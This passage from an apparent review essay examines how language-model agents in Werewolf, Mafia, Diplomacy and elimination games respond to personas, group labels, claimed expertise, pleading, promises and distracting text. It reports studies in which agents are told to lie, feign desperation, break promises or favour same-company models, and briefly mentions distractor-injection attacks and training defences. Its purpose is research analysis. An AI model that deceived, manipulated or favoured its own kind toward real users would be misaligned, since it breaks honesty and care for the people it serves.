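The researchers then reversed the roles to measure how a persona affects the agent that has it. The agent with the persona made the decision after hearing from a partner without one. Its insistence is the percentage of cases in which it kept its position. The most and least insistent personas differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points, somewhat less than the gap in trustworthiness.

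The detailed scores in *From Single to Societal* don't support its conclusion that men and White people are also less insistent. In the persuasion task, women were the least insistent gender on both GPT-4o and Gemini. White agents were the most insistent racial group on Gemini, at 69.1%, just ahead of Asian agents at 69.0%. On science questions with GPT-4o, Black agents gave in most often. The personas affected how firmly agents held their positions, but not in a consistent direction.

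When both agents had personas, they agreed more with a partner from their own group in eleven of twelve comparisons. For example, Gemini agents with racial personas were persuaded in 46.0% of same-race pairs, compared with 33.7% of pairs overall. In the one exception, Gemini agents agreed slightly less in same-race pairs on science questions.

The last experiments used up to six agents and five rounds of discussion. With Gemini, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than the reverse, and the gap grew from 10 to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased. On the science questions, the direction of the effect changed with group size. Pairs reached the right answer more often when the Black agent started with it (67.3% of agreed answers, against 50.5% when the White agent did), but groups of six did better when the White agents started with it (71.3%, against 58.5%). A bias measured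 in pairs may therefore not predict the bias in a seven-player game well.

### Following one's own group

Models are more likely to adopt a wrong answer from members of their own group than from members of another, even when the groups are meaningless. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

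Some of the groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, but others had arbitrary labels, "Group Blue" and "Group Green". With the arbitrary labels, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from the other group 4.2% of the time. Rejecting the other group made the models more accurate because the majority was always wrong. They might have rejected a correct majority from that group just as readily, so the lower figure doesn't show better judgement.

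A participant who gave the right answer didn't always help the model resist a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the lone dissenter came from the other group, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. In the classic experiments with people, by contrast, a single ally greatly reduced conformity. If agents in Werewolf behave like these models, an outsider who defends Mara could make the rest of the group more united against her.

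Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of this effect. They then followed the unlabelled majority 6.7% of the time, their own group 8.1% and the other group 5.6%. Neither group's rate differed significantly from the unlabelled rate, though small effects remained for the blue and green groups. Werewolf agents often reason before they vote, which should give them some protection.

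The groups that matter in Werewolf are hidden, so agents may rely on the ones they can see. Mara's excuse of a meeting suggests that she works in an office. If Petra's instructions also make her an office worker, she might accept the excuse more readily than if they made her a fisherman. This is only a guess, since Soffer and colleagues did not test excuses or hidden roles. A simple test would be to change Petra's persona and keep Mara's message the same.

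### Claims of expertise

Players can also choose their own persona, as the Werewolf agent that claimed to be a tournament champion did. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, studied a related kind of claim outside games. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence in which the user said they had asked some friends, domain experts or other language models the same question. Each sentence cited one to nine of these advisers, who always agreed with one another and were right half the time.

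Nine wrong experts misled the models much more often than nine wrong friends or nine wrong language models. The following table shows how often the four models gave the wrong answer on average. The last column gives the range of their error rates without advice for comparison, since a model may agree with a wrong adviser simply by making its own mistake.

| Questions | Nine wrong experts | Nine wrong language models | No advice |
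|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On reading comprehension, experts who were wrong raised the error rate by about 25 points, while language models that were wrong raised it by only about 5. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

It is less clear that the models were wrong to take the advice into account. Bajaj and Tiganj measured how far the advice moved the log-odds of one model's answers to the reading questions. For this model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrong advice from nine advisers moved the log-odds by an average of 7.97 when the advisers were described as experts, 3.70 when they were described as language models and 2.31 when they were described as friends. If a model initially gave the right answer a probability of 99%, a shift of 7.97 would reduce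 it to 3%, while a shift of 2.31 would reduce it to 91%.

That looks like extreme deference, but nine unanimous experts would be strong evidence. If they had answered independently, each would account for a ninth of the shift, and Bayes' rule gives the accuracy that would justify it:

$$\frac{7.97}{9}\approx 0.886,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.886}}\approx 0.71$$

So the shift is about right if each expert is correct 71% of the time, a modest accuracy for an expert answering a reading question. The same calculation gives 60% for language models and 56% for friends. Real experts would share some mistakes, so nine of them would deserve less weight than this calculation gives them, and a model's log-odds are only a rough measure of its beliefs. Still, the models had no information indicating that the experts in this experiment were right only half the time.

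A single expert had much less influence. When one expert and one language model disagreed about a reading question, the model changed its original answer only 7.1% of the time, though 91% of those changes were towards the expert. Replacing the expert with a friend lowered the two figures to 4.1% and 40%. Overall, the model moved towards the expert in about 6.5% of disagreements and towards the friend in about 1.6%.

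Petra's problem is different because the person claiming expertise also wants her vote. The user in these experiments had no obvious reason to invent nine experts, whereas a wolf loses nothing by calling himself a champion. Even if the claim were true, it would give Petra little reason to believe him, since an expert wolf is better at misleading people. An agent that deferred to experts in Werewolf as the models did here would be making a mistake, but we can't tell from this experiment whether agents do so.

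*Belief in Authority* (2026) criticizes studies that insert lines such as "I am an expert" as unrealistic. The objection is fair for many settings, but such lines are natural in a game where players boast. A player can also sound like an expert without claiming to be one. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, varied credentials and style separately and found that models often mistake formal language for truth. The Werewolf replays with richer vocabulary showed no reliable effect of that kind, although they kept each message's content fixed and used a different model.

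### When a persona makes an agent sound guilty

An assigned persona can also produce behaviour that other players mistake for evidence. *MafiaPersona*, a study in the programme of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, had seven agents play Mafia, each with a persona based on psychological traits. In these games, it was risky for agents to reveal their traits through what they said. Only an abstract of the study appears to be public, so its results are hard to assess.

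The clearest result is that a persona high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, made agents more nervous in all five families of models tested (*d* = 1.80 to 4.07). Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an agent with the persona would score as more nervous than one without it about 90% of the time at *d* = 1.80, and nearly always at 4.07. The abstract doesn't include the measure of nervousness or the comparison group.

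Effects this large could make nervousness a much weaker clue. Suppose, with invented figures, that wolves sound nervous 30% of the time and villagers 15%. With the usual starting probability of 1/3, a nervous player is a wolf with probability 0.5. Then suppose that half the players on each side have a persona that makes them sound nervous 95% of the time. A wolf now sounds nervous 62.5% of the time and a villager 55%, so the probability that a nervous player is a wolf falls to 0.36. Petra can learn almost nothing from a nervous apology in the second game. If she treats it as the same evidence it was in the first, she will suspect many nervous villagers.

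The other personas seem to have been less predictable. The researchers' preregistered predictions were correct in 65.7% of 102 cases (p = 0.002, about what a test against random guessing between two directions would give). Some signs of a persona appeared in agents' private reasoning but not in their speech, while attempts to make a good impression were stronger in their speech. Agents may therefore hide parts of a persona from other players while still acting on it.

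Two of the researchers' own methods for identifying an agent's persona agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This figure doesn't measure how well the other players recognized personas.

Personas may also fade during a game. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds and found that the models gradually drifted back towards their normal behaviour, especially when they had a goal. A game of Werewolf has a goal but is usually much shorter. If a persona did fade, a player who was anxious on the first day might be calm by the third, and the others could mistake the change for a sign of guilt.

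### Whether compliant models play better

Models also differ in temperament without an assigned persona. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, tried to measure how much models tend to persuade or comply, and to relate this to success in Werewolf. They gave 12 models DecisionQE, a 70-question questionnaire about situations such as negotiating or speaking in public. Scores range from 0, for always choosing the most compliant answer, to 100, for always choosing the most persuasive one.

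The models then played eight-player games with random roles. Those nearer the compliant end of the scale won 54–57% of their games, and moderately persuasive ones won 40–51%. The compliant models also survived slightly longer and were better at identifying other players' roles. He et al. suggest that compliant models listen and cooperate well as villagers and attract less attention as wolves.

The questionnaire gives reason for doubt. All the published scores lie between 86.0 (GLM 4) and 94.6 (Kimi K2), so even the "compliant" models usually chose the persuasive answer. Two models would differ by 8.6 points if they gave opposite extreme answers to about six of the 70 questions and matched on the rest. The tested models also wrote 60 of the questions, so the questionnaire may partly reflect what those models rate as persuasive.

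The difference in win rates is also uncertain. Each model played 72 games, so win rates of 51% and 54% correspond to 37 and 39 wins. The best and worst published results are 41 and 29 wins, and that gap would be of borderline statistical significance even if the two models had been chosen before seeing the results. The paper gives win rates only for "representative" models, which makes it harder to tell whether the pattern holds for all twelve.

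In another set of games, the researchers chose which models played the wolves and ran 20 games for each of six arrangements. The paper's main table doesn't name the wolves, but readers can work out which models they were from its figures for how well each model identified roles.

| Wolves | Games won by the wolves |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | 2 of 20, and 2 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Qwen2.5 | 5 of 20 |
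| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 | 9 of 20 |
| GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5 | 9 of 20, and 4 of 20 |

He and colleagues emphasize that the wolves won most often, in 45% of games, in two arrangements with compliant wolves. GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, the two most compliant models with published scores, were the wolves in one of those arrangements, but they won only 20% of games when the other roles changed. Gemini 3.5 and Qwen2.5 won more often than that, although Gemini had the second-highest score for persuasiveness.

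Across all the games, the more compliant pairs won 22 of 60 as wolves and the more persuasive pairs won 9 of 60. This difference supports the researchers' case and is unlikely to be chance, but much of it comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Without those two models, the comparison is 22 of 60 (37%) against 5 of 20 (25%), which chance could easily explain. GPT-3.5 is by far the oldest model in the study, and the study doesn't control for general ability, so GPT-3.5 may have lost because it plays badly, not because it is too persuasive. Changing the wolves also changed which models were left to play the villagers, so a weak village side could have made the wolves look good.

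A more basic problem is that the program probably supplied much of the agents' wording, which would leave little room for a persuasive or compliant manner to show. In the printed dialogue from the first day of one game, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 all open with exactly the same sentence about keeping their roles secret, and GPT-3.5, GLM, Claude and Qwen share a different opening. Seven models from six companies would not do this by accident.

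Both wolves in that game also justify their suspicions by saying that somebody's perspective looks "somewhat like agenda-setting", a phrase none of the villagers uses. If wolves regularly had their own stock phrases, a careful observer could identify them by wording alone. This is only one day from one game, but the rest of the transcripts are worth checking, because villagers' success might depend partly on noticing such phrases.

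He and colleagues also ran 20 games in which a person joined seven models. The village side won 7 of 10 games with a human villager, seer or witch, and the wolves won 8 of 10 with a human wolf. The researchers see this as consistent with their other results, because people scored as more compliant than the models on the questionnaire. But people may just be better wolves than these models, and ten games of each kind are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

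A stronger test would use one model for every player and instruct some copies to be accommodating and others to be assertive. The players would then be equally capable, apart from any effect of the instructions. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in win rates would take roughly 400 games of each kind. The same games could include Mara's excuse, to test whether an accommodating Petra forgives Mara more often than an assertive Petra, and whether the accommodating Petra is equally forgiving when Mara is a wolf.

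## Appeals to pity, fairness and prior commitments in Diplomacy and elimination games

Besides relying on Petra to be accommodating, Mara can plead for mercy, argue that voting her out would be unfair, or say she had promised someone else her vote. These appeals have limited scope in Werewolf because Petra needs to know whether Mara is a wolf. They matter more in games without secret roles, where players choose whom to help.

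Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 supply centres, the territories that sustain armies and fleets. Players negotiate before each move, often in private, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A single unit can rarely drive out another, so players need support from allies, but the rules do not require anyone to keep a promise.

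### Turkey's one chance to make peace

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. After each round of negotiation, every agent rates its relationship with each other power from -2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). To study persuasion, the researchers set up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey then had one negotiation phase to improve these relationships.

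The researchers told the model playing Turkey to use a particular method, such as reason, a sincere apology, lies, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. They ran 20 trials of each method and repeated the experiment with different models as Turkey. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played all six listeners. An attempt counted as a success if a listener stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the rating moved only one step to "unfriendly".

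Apologies and lies worked markedly better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had little success. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, or about 13 times out of 120 if one persuading model had six listeners and 20 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini achieved no significant shifts with any of these five methods. A sixth method, a false command, worked 31% of the time, about as often as the best of the other five. Apologies may therefore have worked much better than lies, but this is uncertain because the paper doesn't say exactly what the two percentages measure.

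Duffy and colleagues suggest that Mistral Small may be easier to sway with deception or "authentic displays of regret" than with reasoned argument. But the agent playing Turkey apologized because its instructions told it to, and its apologies and appeals to empathy and fairness did not bind it to any action. It is harder to judge whether the listeners were wrong to resist reasoned argument, because that depends on how good the arguments were.

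The methods probably differed in more than the type of appeal. An agent told to apologize can still add an offer of peace, and one told to lie can invent any news that suits it. If Turkey falsely told Austria that Russia was about to attack, Austria might have good reason to want a new ally. The study also reports no trials in which Turkey negotiated without an assigned method, so some listeners might have softened anyway.

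A better rating may not have helped Turkey much. The study measured relationships after the negotiation, but not whether the listeners then attacked. An agent could raise its rating of Turkey to "unfriendly" and still invade it on the same turn.

### Pretending to be desperate

In an older and better-known study, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 negotiate against itself in three two-player games. The players exchanged resources in the first, split $100 in the second, and agreed a price as seller and buyer in the third. They told the second player, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more resources." They ran each game 80 times with this prompt and 80 times without it.

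According to the paper's abstract, feigned desperation improved payoffs by 20%, but the abstract doesn't specify in which games. The main text reports higher average payoffs and more wins in all three games. The clearest change was in the $100 game. Without the prompt, the second player almost never got more than half and averaged about $49, so a 20% gain would have raised its average to about $59.

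Other players did not always give way to pressure. A player given a second prompt, to be cunning and insulting, won 82% of the $100 games that did not end in a tie. But its average payoff was about $49, because more negotiations ended without a deal and left both sides with nothing.

A self-interested negotiator should not give more to someone who seems desperate, because a desperate player has more to lose if the talks fail and so should accept a worse deal. Whether GPT-4's generosity was a mistake depends on its goal. In the $100 game, its stated goal was only to negotiate a split, so generosity was compatible with its instructions. The seller's goal was to get the highest price, so giving a pleading buyer a discount was a mistake.

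Pity may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt also included an instruction to get more resources, which could make the player demand more. In separate sales games, Bianchi and colleagues found that the final price rose with the seller's opening price (a rank correlation of 0.72). A seller can easily combine pleading with high demands. In an example from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a seller facing a buyer who could pay at most 60 plans to act desperate and to open at 80, so that it can appear to make large concessions. If such a seller gets a good price, this may be due as much to its opening offer as to its hardship story. A cleaner test would fix the sequence of offers and change only the pleading.

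*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a buyer against begging, insulting and stubborn sellers. An untrained Qwen3-30B buyer captured 0.150 of the available gain from the begging seller, 0.045 from the insulting one and nothing from the stubborn one, so begging was the least effective of the three tactics against it. Training on negotiation raised the buyer's share against the begging seller to 0.699. Without results for an ordinary seller, it is unclear whether begging helped at all, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the 2024 finding.

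All these negotiations had two players. In a group, several players can plead at once, and helping one of them usually means hurting another. A player can also explain a refusal by saying they have already promised to help someone else.

### Which promises Diplomacy players keep

A claimed obligation is more useful to a listener if players usually keep their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in each model's messages, and another checked whether that model's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke.

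| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Suppose Italy says it can't join an attack on Austria because it has promised to stay out. These models kept 70–90% of such promises, so if Italy really made one, it will probably stay out. The listener should be less confident if Italy instead says its army is unavailable because it has promised to support Germany, since the models kept only 24–34% of their promises of support. These rates apply to promises the models actually made, and a player who wants to refuse can make up a promise.

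Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that models are beginning to understand strategic cost, because they break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Lack of skill could produce much the same pattern. An agent can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, whereas supporting another unit requires a correctly written order that matches the partner's move. Under the basic prompt, 59% of Mistral Small's orders were holds, which leave a unit where it is. The researchers note that models without special training rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. Since their judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these betrayals may have been errors.

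Diplomacy agents have several excuses that can be true, such as "I meant to support you, but my order was invalid." An agent sees only its own summary of the negotiation when it writes its orders, so it may forget a promise that it left out. It could also truthfully say that it ran out of time, because if it takes more than 30 seconds to respond and further attempts fail, the program sends no message or leaves its units where they are.

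The evidence that promises hold agents back is weaker. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew. It scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 when the players could not negotiate, but only 0.65 points more when they could. Duffy and colleagues think this is because o3's obligations to its friends slowed its conquests. But the reported p-values imply that the 2.45-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

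### Alliances and votes in elimination games

Promises conflict more directly in games modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which players vote one another out and the eliminated players choose the winner. An ally who is useful in the first round may be a rival by the fourth, and any promise of protection limits what a player can offer others later.

*SocialGym* includes a six-player version of this game and Dead Last, in which players vote one another out until three remain. Those three share 100 points only if they all propose the same split. Across 240 games between ten models, another model labelled each speech that declared an alliance with a named player or called for a joint vote against one.

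Speakers kept 79–98% of their declared alliances, depending on the model. These rates overstate loyalty, because an alliance counted as kept if the speaker's next vote was for anyone except the ally, which would happen 73% of the time with random voting. GPT-5-mini kept 98% of 322 alliances, clearly more than chance would produce. The other nine models together kept about seven in eight, but five of them had only 18 to 46 alliances each, and chance could explain each of those five results.

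An agent may declare an alliance with a player it already wants to keep in the game, so even GPT-5-mini's figure doesn't show that a promise changed its vote. Testing the promise's effect would require replaying the vote with the declaration removed.

Calls to vote were more clearly associated with what happened next. Speakers followed their own calls 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 65% of the other players' votes went to the player named in a call, compared with 24% by chance. Other players' votes matched GPT-5-mini's calls most often. After it first called for a vote against someone, 74% of the other players' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time.

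Some of those players would have received votes anyway, since a speaker may pick a target who is already unpopular. In replays of Survivor without discussion, the share of votes that went to the eliminated player fell from 78% to 62%, while random voting would give 55%. Discussion therefore helps players agree on a target, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of calls to vote from the effect of everything else players say.

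The alliance figures describe what speakers do after making a promise, and the voting figures describe whether listeners do what a speaker asks. Neither shows that agents believe a player who cites an earlier promise as a reason for refusing to help. An agent could keep all its own alliances and still assume that everyone else is inventing theirs.

### Finalists from the same company

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) compares 49 models in a larger elimination game. Each game has seven players with anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group, and votes in secret to remove someone. The two survivors then make their cases to the five eliminated players, who pick the winner. Over 999 games, GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, winning 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. Equally skilled players would each win about 14% of their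 games.

In finals between models from different companies, Murphy found that a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own company than other jurors were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The comparison allows for some companies' finalists being more popular in general. OpenAI's models showed the largest preference, at 15.7 points. The estimates were 10.4 points for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but none of these three was statistically significant.

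The 8.3-point gap probably overstates how far these jurors differ from neutral ones, because the comparison group includes jurors from the rival finalist's company, who tend to vote for the rival. If those jurors made up a quarter of the group, a preference of 6.6 points would appear as 8.3.

The finalists may also differ in strength. An OpenAI model that reaches the final while other OpenAI models are eliminated may be unusually strong, so jurors from any company might prefer it. The analysis adjusts for each company's average popularity but not for the strength of individual models. Comparing jurors who voted in the same final would address both problems.

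If the preference is real, jurors must be responding to something other than a label, because they saw only anonymous names. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, told their models which group each participant belonged to. Models from the same company may write similarly or agree about what makes a good player. The juror may also be rewarding a model from the same company for an alliance earlier in the game. If jurors respond to a familiar writing style, that style is a persona cue, even though no player chose it to win votes.

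### An ally who says a promise prevents them from helping

Suppose Petra and Jonas are allies in an elimination game, and Petra asks him to vote against Tomas. Jonas replies, "I can't, because I promised Tomas on the first day that I wouldn't vote against him." Petra wants to predict Jonas's votes, so whether he really made the promise matters much more than it would in Werewolf. If he did, he may refuse to vote against Tomas tomorrow as well.

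Several things in the record could help her.

| Evidence | Supports Jonas | Counts against Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | He mentioned the promise before Petra asked for help | He recently said he was free to vote for anyone |
| Tomas's account | Tomas describes the same promise without hearing Jonas's version | Tomas has never heard of it, or says it has expired |
| Past votes | Jonas avoided voting for Tomas even when this was risky | Jonas has already voted for Tomas |
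| Other promises | Jonas has kept similar promises at some cost | Jonas drops similar promises whenever they become inconvenient |

Tomas's word is weaker evidence than it seems, because a promise that protects him is worth confirming even if it is invented. Suppose Petra thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise is real. If Tomas would confirm a real promise 90% of the time and an invented one 60% of the time, his confirmation raises that chance only to

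$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.60$$

Now suppose Petra instead remembers Jonas mentioning the promise yesterday, before he needed a reason to refuse. If he would have mentioned it 40% of the time with a real promise and 5% of the time without one, the chance that the promise is real rises to 0.89. All these probabilities are invented, but the comparison holds whenever an earlier mention would be much less likely without a real promise.

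Even if Jonas's promise to Tomas is real, it doesn't fully excuse him. He may also have promised to help Petra, in which case he has chosen which promise to keep. Petra has learned that he currently puts Tomas's safety ahead of her request.

The game log that Murphy prints contains similar claims. In the third round, a player called FDDZ told the group that it had a pact with QSZX, that neither had ever voted for the other, and that this was verifiable. Votes are secret, but the players could work out FDDZ's vote in the previous round.

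Six players voted in that round, and HQKM was eliminated. QSZX said it had received three votes. HQKM must have received at least as many, so the result was a 3–3 tie, which the program broke at random. XTFR and PXBB both said they had voted for QSZX. HQKM couldn't vote for itself, so its three votes must have come from the other three players.

| Votes for QSZX | Votes for HQKM |
|---|---|
| XTFR | QSZX |
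| PXBB | ZJLW |
| HQKM | FDDZ |

If those three players were telling the truth, FDDZ had kept its pact in that round, as it claimed. But its private reasoning shows that it mistakenly believed ZJLW had voted against QSZX, so it then voted against ZJLW to protect its ally.

Other pacts in the game were much looser. XTFR's pacts not to vote for certain players had exceptions for evasive, contradictory or chaotic behaviour, and XTFR decided what counted. In the last elimination round it voted against ZJLW despite what it called their strong ties. An agent with such a pact can cite it to explain why it won't vote for a player, then cite an exception if it later wants to vote for them.

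QSZX explained privately that it would not vote for PXBB because the two had agreed that round not to vote for each other. PXBB voted against QSZX in the same round and did not mention an agreement in its explanation. Murphy does not print their private conversation, so PXBB may have broken a promise or QSZX may have misunderstood what PXBB said. QSZX was eliminated with three of the five votes, and PXBB won the game.

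## Irrelevant text and inattentive users in tests outside games

Promises and past votes help an agent only if it can find them in its prompt, among everything else the players have said. A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, so it can't stop listening to a story about somebody's meeting as a bored person can. It can give the story very little weight, but it first has to recognize that it should, and it can get this wrong. A distractor can therefore lead Petra to a worse vote even if she believes none of it.

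The clearest measurements of this effect come from tests outside games.

### Old chats, random documents and near-matches

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven models 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, social bias, attitudes and customer service. Each model answered each question in four conditions. One condition had no distractor. In the other three, the question followed a set of random documents, twenty old conversations between a chatbot and its users, or a near-match, which is text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. A model wrote most of the near-matches, and the researchers filtered out any that changed the right answer or gave it away.

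The old conversations are the closest of these to table talk. The table shows each model's average score out of 100.

| Model | No distractor | Old chats | Random documents | Near-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 62.5 | 70.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 56.9 | 65.2 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 35.0 |
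| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 32.4 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 6.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the lowest score in the table, the 8-billion-parameter model's 6.3 with near-matches. It also depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which falls sharply if a single score is near zero. This model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

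Old chats have a less dramatic but more consistent effect. All seven models lose between 10 and 14 points, measured by ordinary averages.

Scores fell most in some of the tasks most like a game. In the retail test, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records for the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 after old chats, but only to 70.4 after random documents. The score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 67.8 to 32.2 after chats and to 56.9 after documents. On one of the document-search tests, old chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than a point. Perhaps a model confuses the current conversation with an old one more easily than with a document. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit this explanation, because its retail score fell to 36.1 in both conditions.

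Distraction might also make persona cues more influential. One of the eleven tests, BBQ, measures social bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it fell from 94.0 to 84.0 when old chats preceded the questions. The paper's text gives random distractors as the cause of a fall to 60.5, but its table lists that score under near-matches.

Most of these distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, or roughly 9,000 English words, and the old chats were the longest. In Kao and colleagues' Mafia games, ten agents wrote about that much in a day, though their talk was probably more relevant. The human players used for comparison wrote about 140 words a day, so the distractor results may have little relevance to a short human game. Mixtures of distractors did more harm than a single type of the same total length, so length doesn't fully explain the effect.

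The old chats did the most damage when they came after the question, because models tended to respond to the last message they received. A Werewolf program avoids this order if it prints the discussion first and the request for a vote last.

### Why tools and longer reasoning may not help

Lee and colleagues then gave the models tools, such as a document search and a calculator. Without distractors, these agents did better than the plain models, but they did worse in all three conditions with distractors. The researchers suggest that agents accept what their tools return, and that a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Petra could make a similar mistake if she included a digression in her summary of the day and then relied on the summary.

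Longer reasoning didn't reliably protect the models either. The researchers generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained near-matches, the longer answers were less accurate on every test they examined. This doesn't prove that reasoning caused the errors, since a model that is already confused may write more, but it makes it harder to assume that step-by-step reasoning will help against distractors as it did against group pressure in Soffer and colleagues' experiments.

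A separate analysis of one small model examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The model gave more attention to irrelevant text when it answered wrongly. This fits the idea that such text can directly interfere with an answer, though the extra attention could also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause.

### Training models to ignore distractors

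As a remedy, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts. Their method, RARE, rewards the model for answering correctly and for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of its input. The next table compares RARE with other approaches when old chats come before the question.

| Model | No remedy | Special prompt | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward for right answers | RARE |
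|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |

RARE helped all three models, though the largest gained only about one point. The special prompt and the fine-tuning made results worse. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3 4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the eleven scores behind the second figure average 44.7. Qwen3 4B also scored 46.5 with old chats in the main results, before any training, so the two tables probably use different versions or settings.

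Applying RARE to Werewolf would require labeling the useful parts of a discussion. That is difficult even after the game, when everyone's role is known, because a villager's sincere but mistaken accusation may have been worth considering.

People can also write distracting text deliberately to make a model fail. To defend against this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples and then trained them to prefer responses that stayed on task (*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*). They report gains of more than 50 points against difficult distractors. They did not use games, so the defence may not work against ordinary chatter from other players.

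### Distractor agents that did little harm

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects with a different kind of distractor. Its system answers questions about industrial equipment, such as data-centre chillers. A coordinating agent reads each question and decides which specialist agents to call. The researchers added ten distractor agents to its list, including one that repeats its input, one that returns unrelated facts and one that answers questions about company leave. The table shows the task-completion scores of seven models acting as coordinator.

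| Model | Without distractor agents | With distractor agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 40 |
| Mistral Large | 42 | 40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46 | 48 |
| Llama 3 405B | 41 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 41 |

Patel and colleagues read the improvement in Llama 3 405B as a sign that it corrects itself well in ambiguous situations. Chance is a simpler explanation, since no score changed by more than five and the changes went in both directions. The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper labels them inconsistently. They are presented as percentages for 99 scenarios, but GPT-4.1's 52 appears again in a table of 65 tasks, where the text describes it as about 80%, which is correct only if 52 is a count (52 of 65).

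The main difference from *Lost in the Noise* is that the coordinator could choose not to call a distractor agent. An agent it didn't call added only a description to the prompt, whereas the old chats put thousands of words before every question. Some of the ten agents may also have been useful, such as one that summarizes sensor data. The prompts also contained worked examples, which could have guided the coordinator towards the right specialists. When the researchers removed the examples in a separate test, GPT-4.1's score fell from 52 to 22.

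A Werewolf player can't choose whether to receive other players' messages, so table talk is closer to the old chats than to an unused agent on a list.

### Forgetting that looks like forgiveness

Even relevant messages can interfere with one another when later ones revise earlier ones. In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on long records of changing facts, such as successive versions of an encyclopedia article. The systems correctly answered 47.5% of simple questions about the latest version, but only 21.0% of questions about an earlier one. Accuracy fell as the number of intervening updates grew. Most errors arose when the systems stored or retrieved information, before they tried to answer.

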